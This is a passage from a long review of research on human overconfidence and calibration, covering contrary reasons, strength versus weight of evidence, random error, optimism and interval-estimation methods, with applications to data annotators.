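In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the rated strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and at 0.39 with that of the first reason against the rejected one. It didn't correlate at all with the strength of the contrary reasons. So people who had just written out the case against their answer still ignored it when deciding how sure to be of one answer compared with another. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing contrary reasons lowers confidence in all answers. That would improve calibration, but it wouldn't do much to identify the doubtful answers.

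Later attempts to repeat the benefit have often failed. Perceptronics describes one by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein, in which people listed reasons on both sides and were no better calibrated afterwards. Asking people to think of why they might be wrong may also simply hint that they should lower the number. To avoid this hint, Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein showed some people a question with one possible answer, to be judged true or false, and showed others the same question with a second possible answer added. People who saw both answers were still overconfident, but less so. This is better evidence that people neglect alternatives until they are shown one.

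### Strong evidence and solid evidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) argued that people attend far more to the strength of evidence, meaning how clearly it points one way, than to the weight it deserves. For example, a warm letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate is strong evidence but deserves little weight. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports the experiments in an earlier draft.

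In the clearest of these, 16 Stanford students had to imagine a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun. They didn't know which side. They saw the results of some spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If both directions are equally likely at the start, then

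odds = 1.5^(heads − tails)

The odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails, so any sample with five more heads than tails gives odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or a probability of 88%. The students saw four such samples.

| Sample | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 heads, 2 tails | 78% | 88% | 77% |
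| 11 heads, 6 tails | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 58% | 88% | 60% |

For most samples, the students' stated confidence was close to the share of heads. This made them slightly overconfident about a short, lopsided sample and badly underconfident about a long, nearly even one. In a statistical model of all twelve samples, strength influenced their answers nearly six times as much as sample size, though the two should have had equal influence.

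Students also neglected other kinds of background information. In one experiment, they knew before any spins that a coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads. After nine heads in ten spins, the correct probability that it favoured heads was 74%, but their median report was 85%. When the initial chance was 90%, five heads in ten spins should have left it unchanged, but they said 60%. In another experiment, students saw ten heads in twelve spins and judged how likely the coin was to be of a type that gives 60% heads. When the alternative was a type that gives 50% heads, they said 85% and the correct figure was 80%. When the alternative was a type that gives 25% heads, they said 90% and the correct figure was 99.9%. As with the contrary reasons, they looked at how well the evidence fitted one answer and paid little attention to how well it fitted the other.

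Griffin and Tversky then tried to extend the idea beyond coins. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes and predicted how that person would play a game in which players could cooperate or exploit each other. They also predicted their own choices. They were about equally confident in both predictions, at 83% for the stranger and 84% for themselves, but they were right 68% of the time about the stranger and 81% about themselves. On this account, a short interview leaves a clear impression based on very little evidence. That is plausible, but Griffin and Tversky didn't measure strength and weight separately in this study, and without such a measure the theory can explain almost any result after the fact.

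### Turning a feeling into a number

Two experiments give little support to the idea that people have a sound sense of how sure to be but put the wrong number on it. If they misunderstood the scale, a better explanation should help. Perceptronics reports an experiment in which 71 people answered 200 questions, about half of them after long instructions on what probabilities and calibration mean. The instructions had no effect on their confidence or calibration. In another experiment, people first sorted questions into piles by how sure they were, then gave each pile a probability. They could compare questions and think again, but they did no better than people who used the normal method.

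A third comparison suggests that people can change their confidence ratings without improving the judgment behind them. Eight academics who studied confidence judgments, and so knew about overconfidence, answered 500 general-knowledge questions. They overcorrected and were underconfident, while twelve untrained people were overconfident. But the academics' confidence still changed far too little between easy and hard questions. The researchers considered this adjustment a technical correction, the most that anyone can get from reading about the subject.

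### Were the questions unfair?

All of this assumes that the overconfidence is real. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that researchers had produced much of it by choosing misleading questions. Peter Juslin independently developed a similar theory.

Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger and doesn't know their populations. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, this person looks for a cue, such as whether only one of the cities has a football team in the top division. Among large West German cities at the time, the city with the team was the larger in 91% of such pairs. People learn these frequencies from experience, so this person picks the city with the team and reports about 91% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated across all the pairs to which the cue applies. But quiz writers tend to choose questions where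 the usual cue gives the wrong answer. For example, almost everyone thinks New York is further north than Rome, but Rome is further north. A test with many questions of this kind will make a well-calibrated person look overconfident.

To test whether the choice of questions contributes to overconfidence, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The students were right 71.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 70.8%. On fifty general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, the same students were right 52.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 66.7%. The 13.8 points of overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions therefore disappeared on the randomly drawn pairs. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new draw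 of cities, overconfidence was 2 to 4 points on the random pairs and 14 to 16 points on the general-knowledge questions.

The students still weren't perfectly calibrated on random questions. When they were 100% sure about a pair of cities, they were right only 90.8% of the time, but they were underconfident at the low end of the scale, so the two errors cancelled out in the average.

Griffin and Tversky replied that the random questions were easier. Students answered 72% of them correctly, and the hard–easy effect predicts little overconfidence at that level. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to control for difficulty by picking fifty pairs of cities that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions. The students were just as overconfident on these pairs, which Gigerenzer's team took as proof that selection causes overconfidence whatever the subject. But picking pairs that many people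 got wrong means picking hard pairs, so the comparison can't separate selection from difficulty.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. They found that random and selected question sets still differed after accounting for difficulty, so how the questions are chosen seems to matter apart from how hard they are.

Trick questions are unlikely to fully explain overconfidence. To avoid them, Griffin and Tversky asked 111 students about twelve events in the coming two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would avoid defeat in their next two games. Nobody could know in advance which outcomes would be surprising. The students' average confidence was 77%, but they were right 62% of the time. The researchers still thought up the events, so this wasn't a random sample either, and one or two upsets among only twelve could have changed the result.

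### Random error

An analyst can find miscalibration even when the questions are fair and the people are unbiased. Suppose an annotator judges a set of cells, half with a 0.6 chance of being cancerous and half with a 0.8 chance. The annotator senses the right chance each time but reports it with an error of −0.2, 0 or +0.2, each equally likely. Cells with a true chance of 0.6 then get reports of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and those with a true chance of 0.8 get reports of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

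A calibration curve groups the cells by report. Every report of 1.0 comes from a cell with a true chance of 0.8. Half of the reports of 0.8 also come from cells with a true chance of 0.8, and the other half come from cells with a true chance of 0.6, so 70% of them prove true.

| Report | Share of all reports | Share that prove true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/6 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 70% |
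| 1.0 | 1/6 | 80% |

The average report and the overall share of true cases are both 70%, so the average bias is zero. But the curve is much too flat, and an analyst would conclude that "certain" means 80%. Murphy's calibration error is 0.02, as large as that of the plainly overconfident annotator in the first worked case. The noise also lowers resolution, which the curve doesn't show, from the 0.01 the annotator would get by reporting the true chances to about 0.003.

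If we group the same cells by their true chance instead, the problem disappears, and cells with a true chance of 80% get an average report of 80%. Near the top of the scale, this grouping even produces underconfidence, because someone who should say 100% can only err downwards. With the same errors, the reports would be 80%, 100% and 100%, which average 93%.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) resolved a contradiction between two lines of research by showing that random error can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence from the same judgments. Researchers studying how people revise their opinions had generally found underconfidence when they averaged the reports at each known correct probability, while calibration researchers had generally found overconfidence when they averaged the outcomes at each reported probability.

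Juslin and colleagues point out that random error in the reports can also produce the appearance of a hard–easy effect. In the half-range task, someone who has no idea should say 50% and can't go lower. A downward error, no error and an upward error of 20 points would therefore give reports of 50%, 50% and 70%, which average 57%, although only 50% of the answers would be correct. On easy questions, random error lowers the average report instead. A model based on random errors typically came within about three points of the observed calibration curve in almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory.

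Luck adds to the hard–easy effect because the share of correct answers is part of the overconfidence score. Suppose several people each know enough to get 75% right and report 75% confidence on average. One who gets lucky and scores 80% looks five points underconfident, while another who scores 70% looks five points overconfident. Overconfidence therefore appears to fall as scores rise, even though everyone is calibrated. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for this and for the ends of the scale, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared from the studies they reviewed, and they found very little support for a bias in how people process evidence.

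Merkle expressed the argument as a mathematical condition in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. If t is the true chance of being right on a question, tests will show a hard–easy effect whenever the variance of the reporting error is smaller than the average of t(1 − t). That average is 0.167 when true chances are spread evenly between 50 and 100%. Estimates of the error variance from real data lie between 0.015 and 0.03 (it is 0.027 in the example above). The condition therefore holds in practically every realistic experiment, even for a perfect judge, so we can't use the hard–easy effect to decide which explanation of overconfidence is right.

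### What the corrections leave standing

Calling random error an artefact makes sense if it enters only when people write down the number, but it can also enter earlier. Suppose someone knows nothing about a set of two-option questions, but on two out of three of them a random hunch raises their confidence in one answer from 50% to 70%. They choose that answer and report 70%, and on the remaining questions they report 50%. Their average report is 63%, but only half of their answers are right. The error is random, but the person really does trust a worthless hunch, so I would count this as overconfidence.

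Harvey (1997) made the related complaint that researchers who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction matters less to anyone who has to use the confidence reports, since the answers an annotator marks "100%" are still right only 80% of the time.

The coin experiment is the best example of a finding that neither random error nor unfair questions can easily explain. The correct answer was 88% for all four samples, so purely random errors should have produced similar answers to each, but the medians ranged from 60% to 92.5%. The questions were also fair, because the right answer followed from the instructions. However, the experiment used a puzzle about coins and only 16 students, so it shows that the bias exists but not how much of everyday overconfidence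 it causes.

A second case is the national security officials' tendency to favor whichever version of a question they saw. Random error doesn't easily explain this, because it would mostly cancel over so many answers. Nor do misleading questions, because they would mislead in both versions. This tendency isn't the same as general overconfidence.

The review by Juslin and colleagues covers only general-knowledge questions with two answers, so its conclusions may not apply to overprecision in the range task. Moore and Healy consider overprecision more persistent than the other kinds of overconfidence.

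### When a rational person should expect to miss

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, ask whether a rational person should expect to be calibrated in the first place. They consider someone whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability theory. If this person learns the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next, the answer is always yes. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) likewise shows that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Without feedback, however, the answer is yes only if the person regards the events as independent. (This applies to events that are exchangeable, roughly those so alike that their order makes no difference.)

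Suppose an annotator has to judge a hundred online comments for a client who hasn't explained how strict to be. The annotator thinks the client is equally likely to be strict and call 90% of them abusive, or lenient and call 50% abusive. The comments all look much the same, so the right probability for each is 70%. But the client will call close to either 90% or 50% of them abusive, so the annotator knows in advance that they will almost certainly look badly miscalibrated, even though they have made no mistake. After seeing the client's verdicts on the first twenty comments, the annotator could switch to about 90% or 50% and be calibrated from then on.

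Such dependence is hard to avoid. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see any two events as independent. If an annotator suspects they are overconfident, every mistake they discover is a reason to doubt their other labels.

This can't explain why people are overconfident so much more often than underconfident. In the example, the annotator is as likely to be twenty points too low as too high, so the misses should cancel out over many clients. Kadane and Lichtenstein themselves suspect that the earlier findings of overconfidence are sound, but they write that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

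### What each explanation predicts about training

If people overlook contrary evidence, asking them for reasons against their chosen answer should help immediately, on any subject and without feedback. The request would have to stay in the task until it became a habit. Listing reasons also takes time, and the volunteers who listed all of theirs had about three minutes per question. A general warning shouldn't help much, and it didn't when Gigerenzer and colleagues told half of their students in Konstanz that most people overestimate their knowledge. Those students were as confident as the others.

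A bias towards strong evidence is harder to train away because it makes people overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. Trainees who learn to lower all their confidence reports will do better after five heads in a row but worse after 19 heads in 33 spins. They would have to learn how far to trust each kind of evidence, probably one task at a time.

Errors in how people translate their confidence into numbers should be the easiest to fix. Seeing their own results once should show people how often they are right when they say "90%", and the lesson should apply to every subject on which they use the same scale. Koriat and colleagues thought the training results of their day only partly supported this, since people improved quickly but did not carry the improvement over to different material.

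The dispute about unfair questions also applies to gold items, the items with known answers that project managers mix into annotators' work. If a manager picks gold items because they tend to mislead people, well-calibrated annotators will look overconfident, and feedback on those items will teach them to be underconfident on the rest of their work. Drawing the gold items at random from the real work avoids this.

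To reduce random error, annotators need to report their confidence more consistently. Advice to be less confident won't help an annotator whose average confidence is already right. Averaging several independent reports on each item would also reduce the noise and recover some of the lost resolution, which a correction formula can't do. Random error can also make useless training look effective. The annotators who seem most overconfident on a first test will include many who were unlucky, and they will tend to look better on a second test even if the training does nothing. To find out whether a course works, its organisers need a comparison group that didn't take it.

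If Kadane and Lichtenstein are right, even a perfect course can't teach annotators how strict the next client will be, so they also need to see some outcomes from each new batch while they work on it.

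## Optimism about oneself and about wanted outcomes

People often care which answer is true, and hoping for one may raise the probability they give it. None of the explanations so far depends on such hopes. Optimism here means putting too much probability on good outcomes, while overconfidence means being too certain in either direction.

Optimism is different from overconfidence. Suppose two people each apply for many jobs and get 20% of them. The first gives each application a 35% chance of success. She is optimistic but not overconfident, since she is only 65% sure of being rejected and is rejected 80% of the time. The second gives each application a 5% chance. He is pessimistic but overconfident, since he is 95% sure of being rejected and is also rejected 80% of the time.

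A calibration curve can hide optimism completely. If someone's confidence reports are ten points too high for statements they want to be true and ten points too low for statements they want to be false, the errors can cancel out at every confidence level. To find the bias, an analyst has to know which answer the person wanted and plot the two kinds of statement separately.

### Comparing one's own risks with other people's

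Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. Later studies often used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), on the reasoning that an unbiased group's answers should average zero.

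Harris and Hahn (2011) objected, in a "cautionary note" on this research, that unbiased people can produce the same results. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the objection with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine 100 people who know their own future. Six will get the disease, so they answer +3. The other 94 have no risk at all, which is slightly below the average of 6%, so they answer −1. The group's average is

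0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

The six would have to answer almost +16 to bring the average to zero, but the scale ends at +3. The result therefore looks like optimism, even though everyone has answered sensibly.

Small samples add to the problem. A random sample of 100 people has a 44% chance of including fewer than six future patients and a 39% chance of including more than six. With five, the average falls to −0.80. Having too few future patients can lower the average even without a bounded scale. If people answered in percentage points, future patients would say +94 and everyone else −6, so the average would be zero with six future patients but −1 with five.

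A third problem affects people who don't know their future. People tend to overestimate rare risks, so suppose everyone thinks the 6% risk is 10%. Suppose also that 80% of future patients have a family history of the disease, compared with 20% of everyone else. Someone who reasons correctly from the mistaken 10% will estimate their own risk at 31% with a family history and 3% without. About 24% of people have a family history, so the average estimate of their own risk is 9.3%. That is above the true 6% but below the 10% they assume for the average person, so they look optimistic.

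Researchers can use rare good events to distinguish real optimism from these artefacts. Most people will never experience such events, so an unbiased group should look pessimistic, whereas optimists should still rate their chances above average. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events compared with the average student's, on a scale from −5 to +5. Their answers averaged −0.32 for bad events, which looks like optimism, but −0.46 for good events, which looks like pessimism. They thought they were more likely than average to own a home (+1.28) but less likely to start on a salary above £40,000 (−1.38). The students' estimates of how common the events were accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and how much they wanted each event accounted for nothing further.

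So answers to these comparative questions are poor evidence of optimism. People could still have a real optimistic bias that this method can't detect. Comparing their forecasts with what later happens to them is a safer test.

### Finishing later than planned

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Those who finished before the records ended had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 56. Only 30% of all the students met their own date. The researchers had also asked for a date that assumed everything would go as badly as possible, and fewer than half met that one. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

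In two further studies, students also reported how sure they were of finishing by the date they had predicted.

| Projects | Average confidence | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| School projects, first study | 74% | 37% |
| Other projects, first study | 70% | 43% |
| School projects, second study | 84% | 44% |

In the first of these, some students knew that the researchers would check their predictions, but they were just as optimistic as the rest. So it seems unlikely that the students were only trying to make a good impression.

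In the second, students thought aloud while they made their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go according to plan, and only 7% were about past experience. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with the new prediction. People who predicted another student's completion time made the opposite error and overestimated it.

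People who plan their own work can picture each step, which an observer usually can't, but the plan leaves out whatever will go wrong. This, more than wishful thinking, may be why they underestimate how long the work will take. In a doctoral thesis, Thomas found that people estimated a task's duration more accurately if they had already done all or most of it. Annotators who label similar items all day may therefore be less prone to this bias than students writing their first thesis.

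### Does wanting an outcome make it seem more likely?

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments that isolate the effect of wanting by changing what people want and keeping everything else the same. In one from 1951, Marks asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from each of several packs. When 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half of the children expected one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with university students and found a much smaller difference. Across all packs, they expected a picture card 61% of the time when they wanted one and 48% of the time when they didn't.

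Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of twelve groups of adults who made such yes-or-no predictions in games of chance. Wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by about 2.3. If half of people would predict a card they didn't want, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

But when people instead reported how likely the outcome was, the effect averaged 0.01 standard deviations across nine groups with 286 people in total, and half of the effects were in the pessimistic direction.

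*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* offers the explanation that people often judge the chances realistically but guess what they want when they have to guess. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 50% chance has no more reason to say "yes" than "no", so a small preference can decide the answer. If annotators behave the same way, a preference could bias their labels when two labels seem about equally likely, while their stated probabilities stay accurate.

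The prizes in these games were small, however, and stronger wishes may have stronger effects. Krizan and Windschitl found that, across five groups that judged events outside games of chance, people did rate wanted outcomes as more likely, but only by 0.20 standard deviations.

### A season of football predictions

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people with much stronger wishes. They followed 386 American football fans through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Every week the fans predicted the winner and points margin of each game, and they earned small sums in gift cards for accurate predictions. The fans predicted that their favourite teams would win 69% of their games, but the teams won half.

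The fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. Their predictions for their favourite team's games did become more closely correlated with the results. They got better at telling which games their team was likely to win, but still predicted too many wins.

Massey and colleagues controlled for team strength and each fan's familiarity with the teams, and the bias remained. It was also stronger in weeks when fans cared more about winning. Wanting a team to win is therefore a plausible cause of the bias, although the study did not randomly assign fans to teams. The researchers add that more explicit feedback might have reduced the bias.

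When the bookmakers' odds implied that a team had a 50% chance of winning, its fans picked it about 70% of the time. A fan who thinks the chances are exactly even can pick their team every time, so this result doesn't show that the fans saw a 50% chance as 70%, as Massey and colleagues describe it. The predicted points margins showed the same bias, but they don't settle whether fans overestimated their team's chances, since anyone who picks a team to win has to give it a positive margin.

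Love, Kopeć and Guest avoided this problem by looking at how many games fans expected their teams to win. According to Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion*, the fans' expectations added up to more than 300 wins. A season had only 256 games at the time, so as a group they must have been too optimistic. They may have exaggerated out of loyalty, but Simmons and Massey, in *Is optimism real?*, found that fans still favoured their own team when a correct prediction would earn them $50 instead of $5.

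### Good news and bad news

Tali Sharot and colleagues have argued that people learn more from good news than from bad, which could explain how optimism survives feedback. Garrett (2017), who works with Sharot, describes an experiment in which people estimate their chance of an event such as a burglary, learn how common it really is, and then estimate their chance again. They typically change their estimate more if the event turns out to be less common than they thought. For good events, such as a promotion, they change it more if the event turns out to be more common.

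Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran the experiment with neutral events. Across three studies with 300 people, participants again changed their estimates more after learning that an event was less common than they had thought. They had no reason to want or fear the events, so optimism can't explain the result. Burton and colleagues concluded that the method was faulty.

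Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, blamed the changes Burton's team had made to the experiment. In their version, the events had an average frequency of about 30%, and people could answer anywhere from 0 to 100%. A first estimate could therefore be 70 points too high but only 30 too low, which left more room for downward corrections. In the original version, frequencies range from 10 to 70% and answers from 3 to 77%, so there is equal room on both sides of the middle.

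Garrett and Sharot then tested 100 new people with the original scale and neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Their main analysis found no difference between upward and downward changes. They also ran three other analyses that Burton's team had used, of which two showed larger upward changes and one showed larger downward changes.

They also pointed out that Burton's team had left a fourth experiment out of the pooled results. With it included, the difference was no longer significant under three of the four methods in Burton's supplementary material, though it came close (p = 0.06 or 0.07).

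Both sides accept that a badly designed scale can produce this pattern without any optimism, but they disagree about whether the original experiment has that fault. The opposite pattern for good events supports Sharot's view, because an excess of downward corrections alone wouldn't produce it. Still, the size of any real bias is very uncertain, because the answer depends so much on the method of analysis.

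### Betting on one's own rank

People may also be optimistic about how they rank against others, though not always. In 2005, Hoelzl and Rustichini let people vote on whether a bonus would go to the better half of the group on a test or be decided by a lottery that gave each person a 50% chance. When the test was hard and the money was real, most chose the lottery, as if they expected to do worse than the others.

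*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) repeated this version with 182 German-speaking crowd workers recruited through the website Prolific. The test was twenty hard word analogies. This time nearly three-quarters voted for the test, although only half could finish in the top half. A second kind of lottery, with a fixed number of winners, made no difference.

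Even this result doesn't prove that the workers overrated themselves. Suppose three-quarters of them do well on the sample questions and two-thirds of those go on to finish in the top half, while none of the others do. Then three-quarters of the workers are right to prefer the test, because it gives them a 67% chance of a bonus, compared with 50% from the lottery. The workers did see three sample questions before they voted, and their results on these helped predict their votes. Some also said they preferred to have control over the outcome. Asking each worker for the probability of finishing in the top half would have been more informative, since calibrated answers must average 50%.

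### Where annotators might be optimistic

Annotators have an obvious reason to be optimistic when they rate their own accuracy, especially if their pay or access to further work depends on it. But when they report how sure they are of a label they chose, they always want the label to be right. A report that is too high is then both optimistic and overconfident, and we can't tell from the numbers whether hope contributed to it. Reports on a fixed statement, such as "this cell is a blast", avoid this problem, and few annotators will care whether the cell is a blast.

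Annotators may well care which answer is right when they judge political arguments, or factual claims that favour their own side. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect someone to check their answer against the facts. They consider the evidence that wishes affect forecasts much weaker than the evidence that wishes affect other judgments, such as how convincing an argument is. If so, annotators are more likely to favour their own side when they rate the quality of an argument than when they label something that could be checked with a gold item.

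None of the experiments described here tested this on annotators' confidence reports. Protte's crowd workers come closest, but they solved word puzzles and bet on their rank. Researchers could test it directly by promising half of the annotators a small bonus for every cell that turns out to be a blast, and the other half a bonus for every normal cell, regardless of how they label it. If wanting an outcome affects annotators as it affected people in the card games, the two groups will label the doubtful cells differently but report similar probabilities.

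## How the form of the question changes the answer

The same people can look almost calibrated or badly overconfident depending on how a researcher asks for their confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Barclay and Peterson in which 70 students estimated ranges for almanac quantities in two ways. When the students divided the possible values into three equally likely parts, 29% of the true values fell in the middle part, close to the ideal of 33%. When they instead named the most likely value and then a value on each side that was half as likely, only 39% of the true values fell between the outer two, although about 75% should for most distributions.

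### Ranges that should almost never miss

In 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked students in Harvard Business School courses for ranges that should almost always contain the true value. They described the limits differently to different groups.

| Limits of the range | Misses expected if calibrated | Observed misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% points | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% points | 0.2% | 40% |
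| Minimum and maximum possible values | Almost none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | Almost none | 38% |

The students missed about as often whichever description they read. They may have had trouble imagining extreme values, so Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to some students' 25%, 50% and 75% points and calculated the extremes from the curve. This didn't reduce the misses, which suggests that the middle of the students' ranges was too narrow as well.

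People set their ranges too narrow even when they had relevant data. Brown gave 31 people 14 questions, each with past figures, such as eight years of consumer prices. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they would have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past figures as the ends of their range.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Random error in the widths explains part of the problem. If a person's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range half the correct width contains the true value 59% of the time, and one 1.5 times the correct width contains it 99% of the time. Someone who gives equal numbers of both has the right width on average, but their ranges contain the true value only 79% of the time. Soll and Klayman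 concluded, however, that the main cause was ranges that were too narrow on average.

They also found that people were somewhat less overconfident when they gave the lower and upper limits in separate answers. People may think of more evidence when they consider each limit by itself.

Even when ranges are too narrow, their widths can show which estimates are likely to be more accurate. Several studies in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the truth. This link between width and error is the range task's counterpart to resolution, and simply widening every range doesn't improve it.

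### Asking for a range or asking about one

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people could have 50% confidence or less in their own ranges, which were supposed to be 90% certain. The ranges contained the true value even less often than that.

People gave ranges of almost the same width when Teigen and Jørgensen asked for a different level of confidence. Whether people look calibrated can therefore depend on the level requested. Budescu and Du found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. A researcher who asks only for 70% ranges could wrongly conclude that people are well calibrated in general.

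In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the true value, instead of producing the range themselves. They turned this into a procedure in which a person judges the probability for one range, then sees a narrower range if that probability was above the target or a wider one if it was below. This repeats until the judged probability matches the target. The final ranges were less overconfident, but the procedure did not train people, who returned to narrow ranges when they had to produce them directly again.

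Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found a similar difference. When students named their own 1% and 99% points, the true value fell outside that range 34% of the time. Other students gave the probability that a quantity exceeded each of five values, for instance that Canada had more than 25 million people. The true value fell outside the ranges calculated from their answers only 5% of the time. But each group had only seven to nine students, and they may have inferred what was plausible from the values in the questions. Murphy and Winkler found the opposite with nine weather forecasters. The five who set their own ranges for the next day's temperature were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for ranges of a fixed width.

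People may give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. The population of Spain is certainly between one million and 500 million, but that range is too wide to be useful. Someone judging a range they were given doesn't have to trade accuracy for informativeness.

### Spreading probability over bins

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tried to make people consider every possible value. For a temperature forecast, their method works as follows:

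1. The researcher divides all possible temperatures into bins, such as below 40°F, 40–49°F and so on up to 110°F or above.
2. The person gives each bin a probability, and the total has to be 100%.
3. A computer starts with the likeliest bin and adds neighbouring bins until it has a range with a total probability of 90%, using only part of the last bin if necessary.

The ranges from this method contained the true value much more often than ordinary 90% ranges.

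| Quantity | Hits, ordinary ranges | Hits, ranges from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 29% | 74% |
| Year a US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, people also gave separate lower and upper limits. These limits contained the correct answer 74% of the time, no better than ordinary ranges, so asking for each limit separately doesn't always help.

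Using bins didn't improve people's estimates, since the midpoints of their ranges were no closer to the truth, but it did widen the ranges. For the presidents, they averaged 36 years instead of 18. The width also depended on the size of the bins. In the Washington experiment, people with ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average, and people with twenty smaller bins to 6.4, which was too few to make their ranges as wide.

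Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that some of the improvement was artificial. People shown a row of empty bins may put a little probability in each, even in those that seem impossible. That would widen the calculated range without making them any less sure of their best guess.

In ten experiments, Hu and Simmons measured every participant's confidence in the same way. In one, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in bins, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. All of them then gave the probability that their prediction was within five points of the real score. These probabilities averaged 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. Fans who filled in bins were about four percentage points more confident than those who did neither.

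The same thing happened when 1,816 people estimated what share of survey respondents had a given preference, such as Thanksgiving over Christmas. It made no difference whether they filled in the bins before or after their best guess. In another experiment, with 1,213 people, the bins had no clear effect. Hu and Simmons concluded that spreading probability across the bins usually reinforces what people already believe.

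Like Haran and colleagues, they did find that bins mostly led to wider ranges. The two results are compatible, because a person can put more probability both near the best guess and in the far tails, leaving less in between. But the widths were a poor guide to how people acted on their confidence. Among the football fans, willingness to bet on a prediction correlated with stated confidence at 0.28 and hardly at all with the width of the range.

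The two teams also disagree about whether people learn anything lasting from using bins. In the experiment on presidents, people who had used bins for eight questions then gave ordinary ranges 21 years wide, compared with 16 years for people who hadn't used bins yet. Hu and Simmons ran what they considered a cleaner test of this effect and couldn't reproduce it.

### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let people choose their own level of confidence. Their procedure asks for

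1. the lowest realistic value
2. the highest realistic value
3. a best guess
4. the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values.

To compare people who choose different levels of confidence, researchers rescale their ranges to the same level, often 80%. For 80%, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 and divide it by the stated confidence. If someone gives a best guess of 40, a range of 30 to 60 and a confidence of 60%, the distances grow by a third and the range becomes roughly 27 to 67.

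In three studies of the four-step format, with 21, 24 and 34 experts on infectious diseases or wildlife, Speirs-Bridge's team found that 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. That was better than in earlier studies, but those used different people and questions. The four-step format also did better in a direct comparison with a three-step version in which the researchers set the confidence level. The estimated benefit was 0.61 standard deviations, but plausible values ranged from 0.04 to 1.18, so it could be tiny.

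The procedure worked less well with people recruited online. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, analysed answers from 550 people in three experiments. The 80% ranges contained the true value 65, 67 and 62% of the time. The rescaling can't account for much of this shortfall. Most people had reported about 75% confidence, so the rescaling widened their ranges by 7%, compared with the 11% needed if errors follow a bell curve.

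Mandel and colleagues mainly tested whether it matters if people give their best guess first or last. The order had no effect on calibration. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, but only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant. All participants used some version of the four steps, so the experiments can't show whether ordinary ranges would have been worse.

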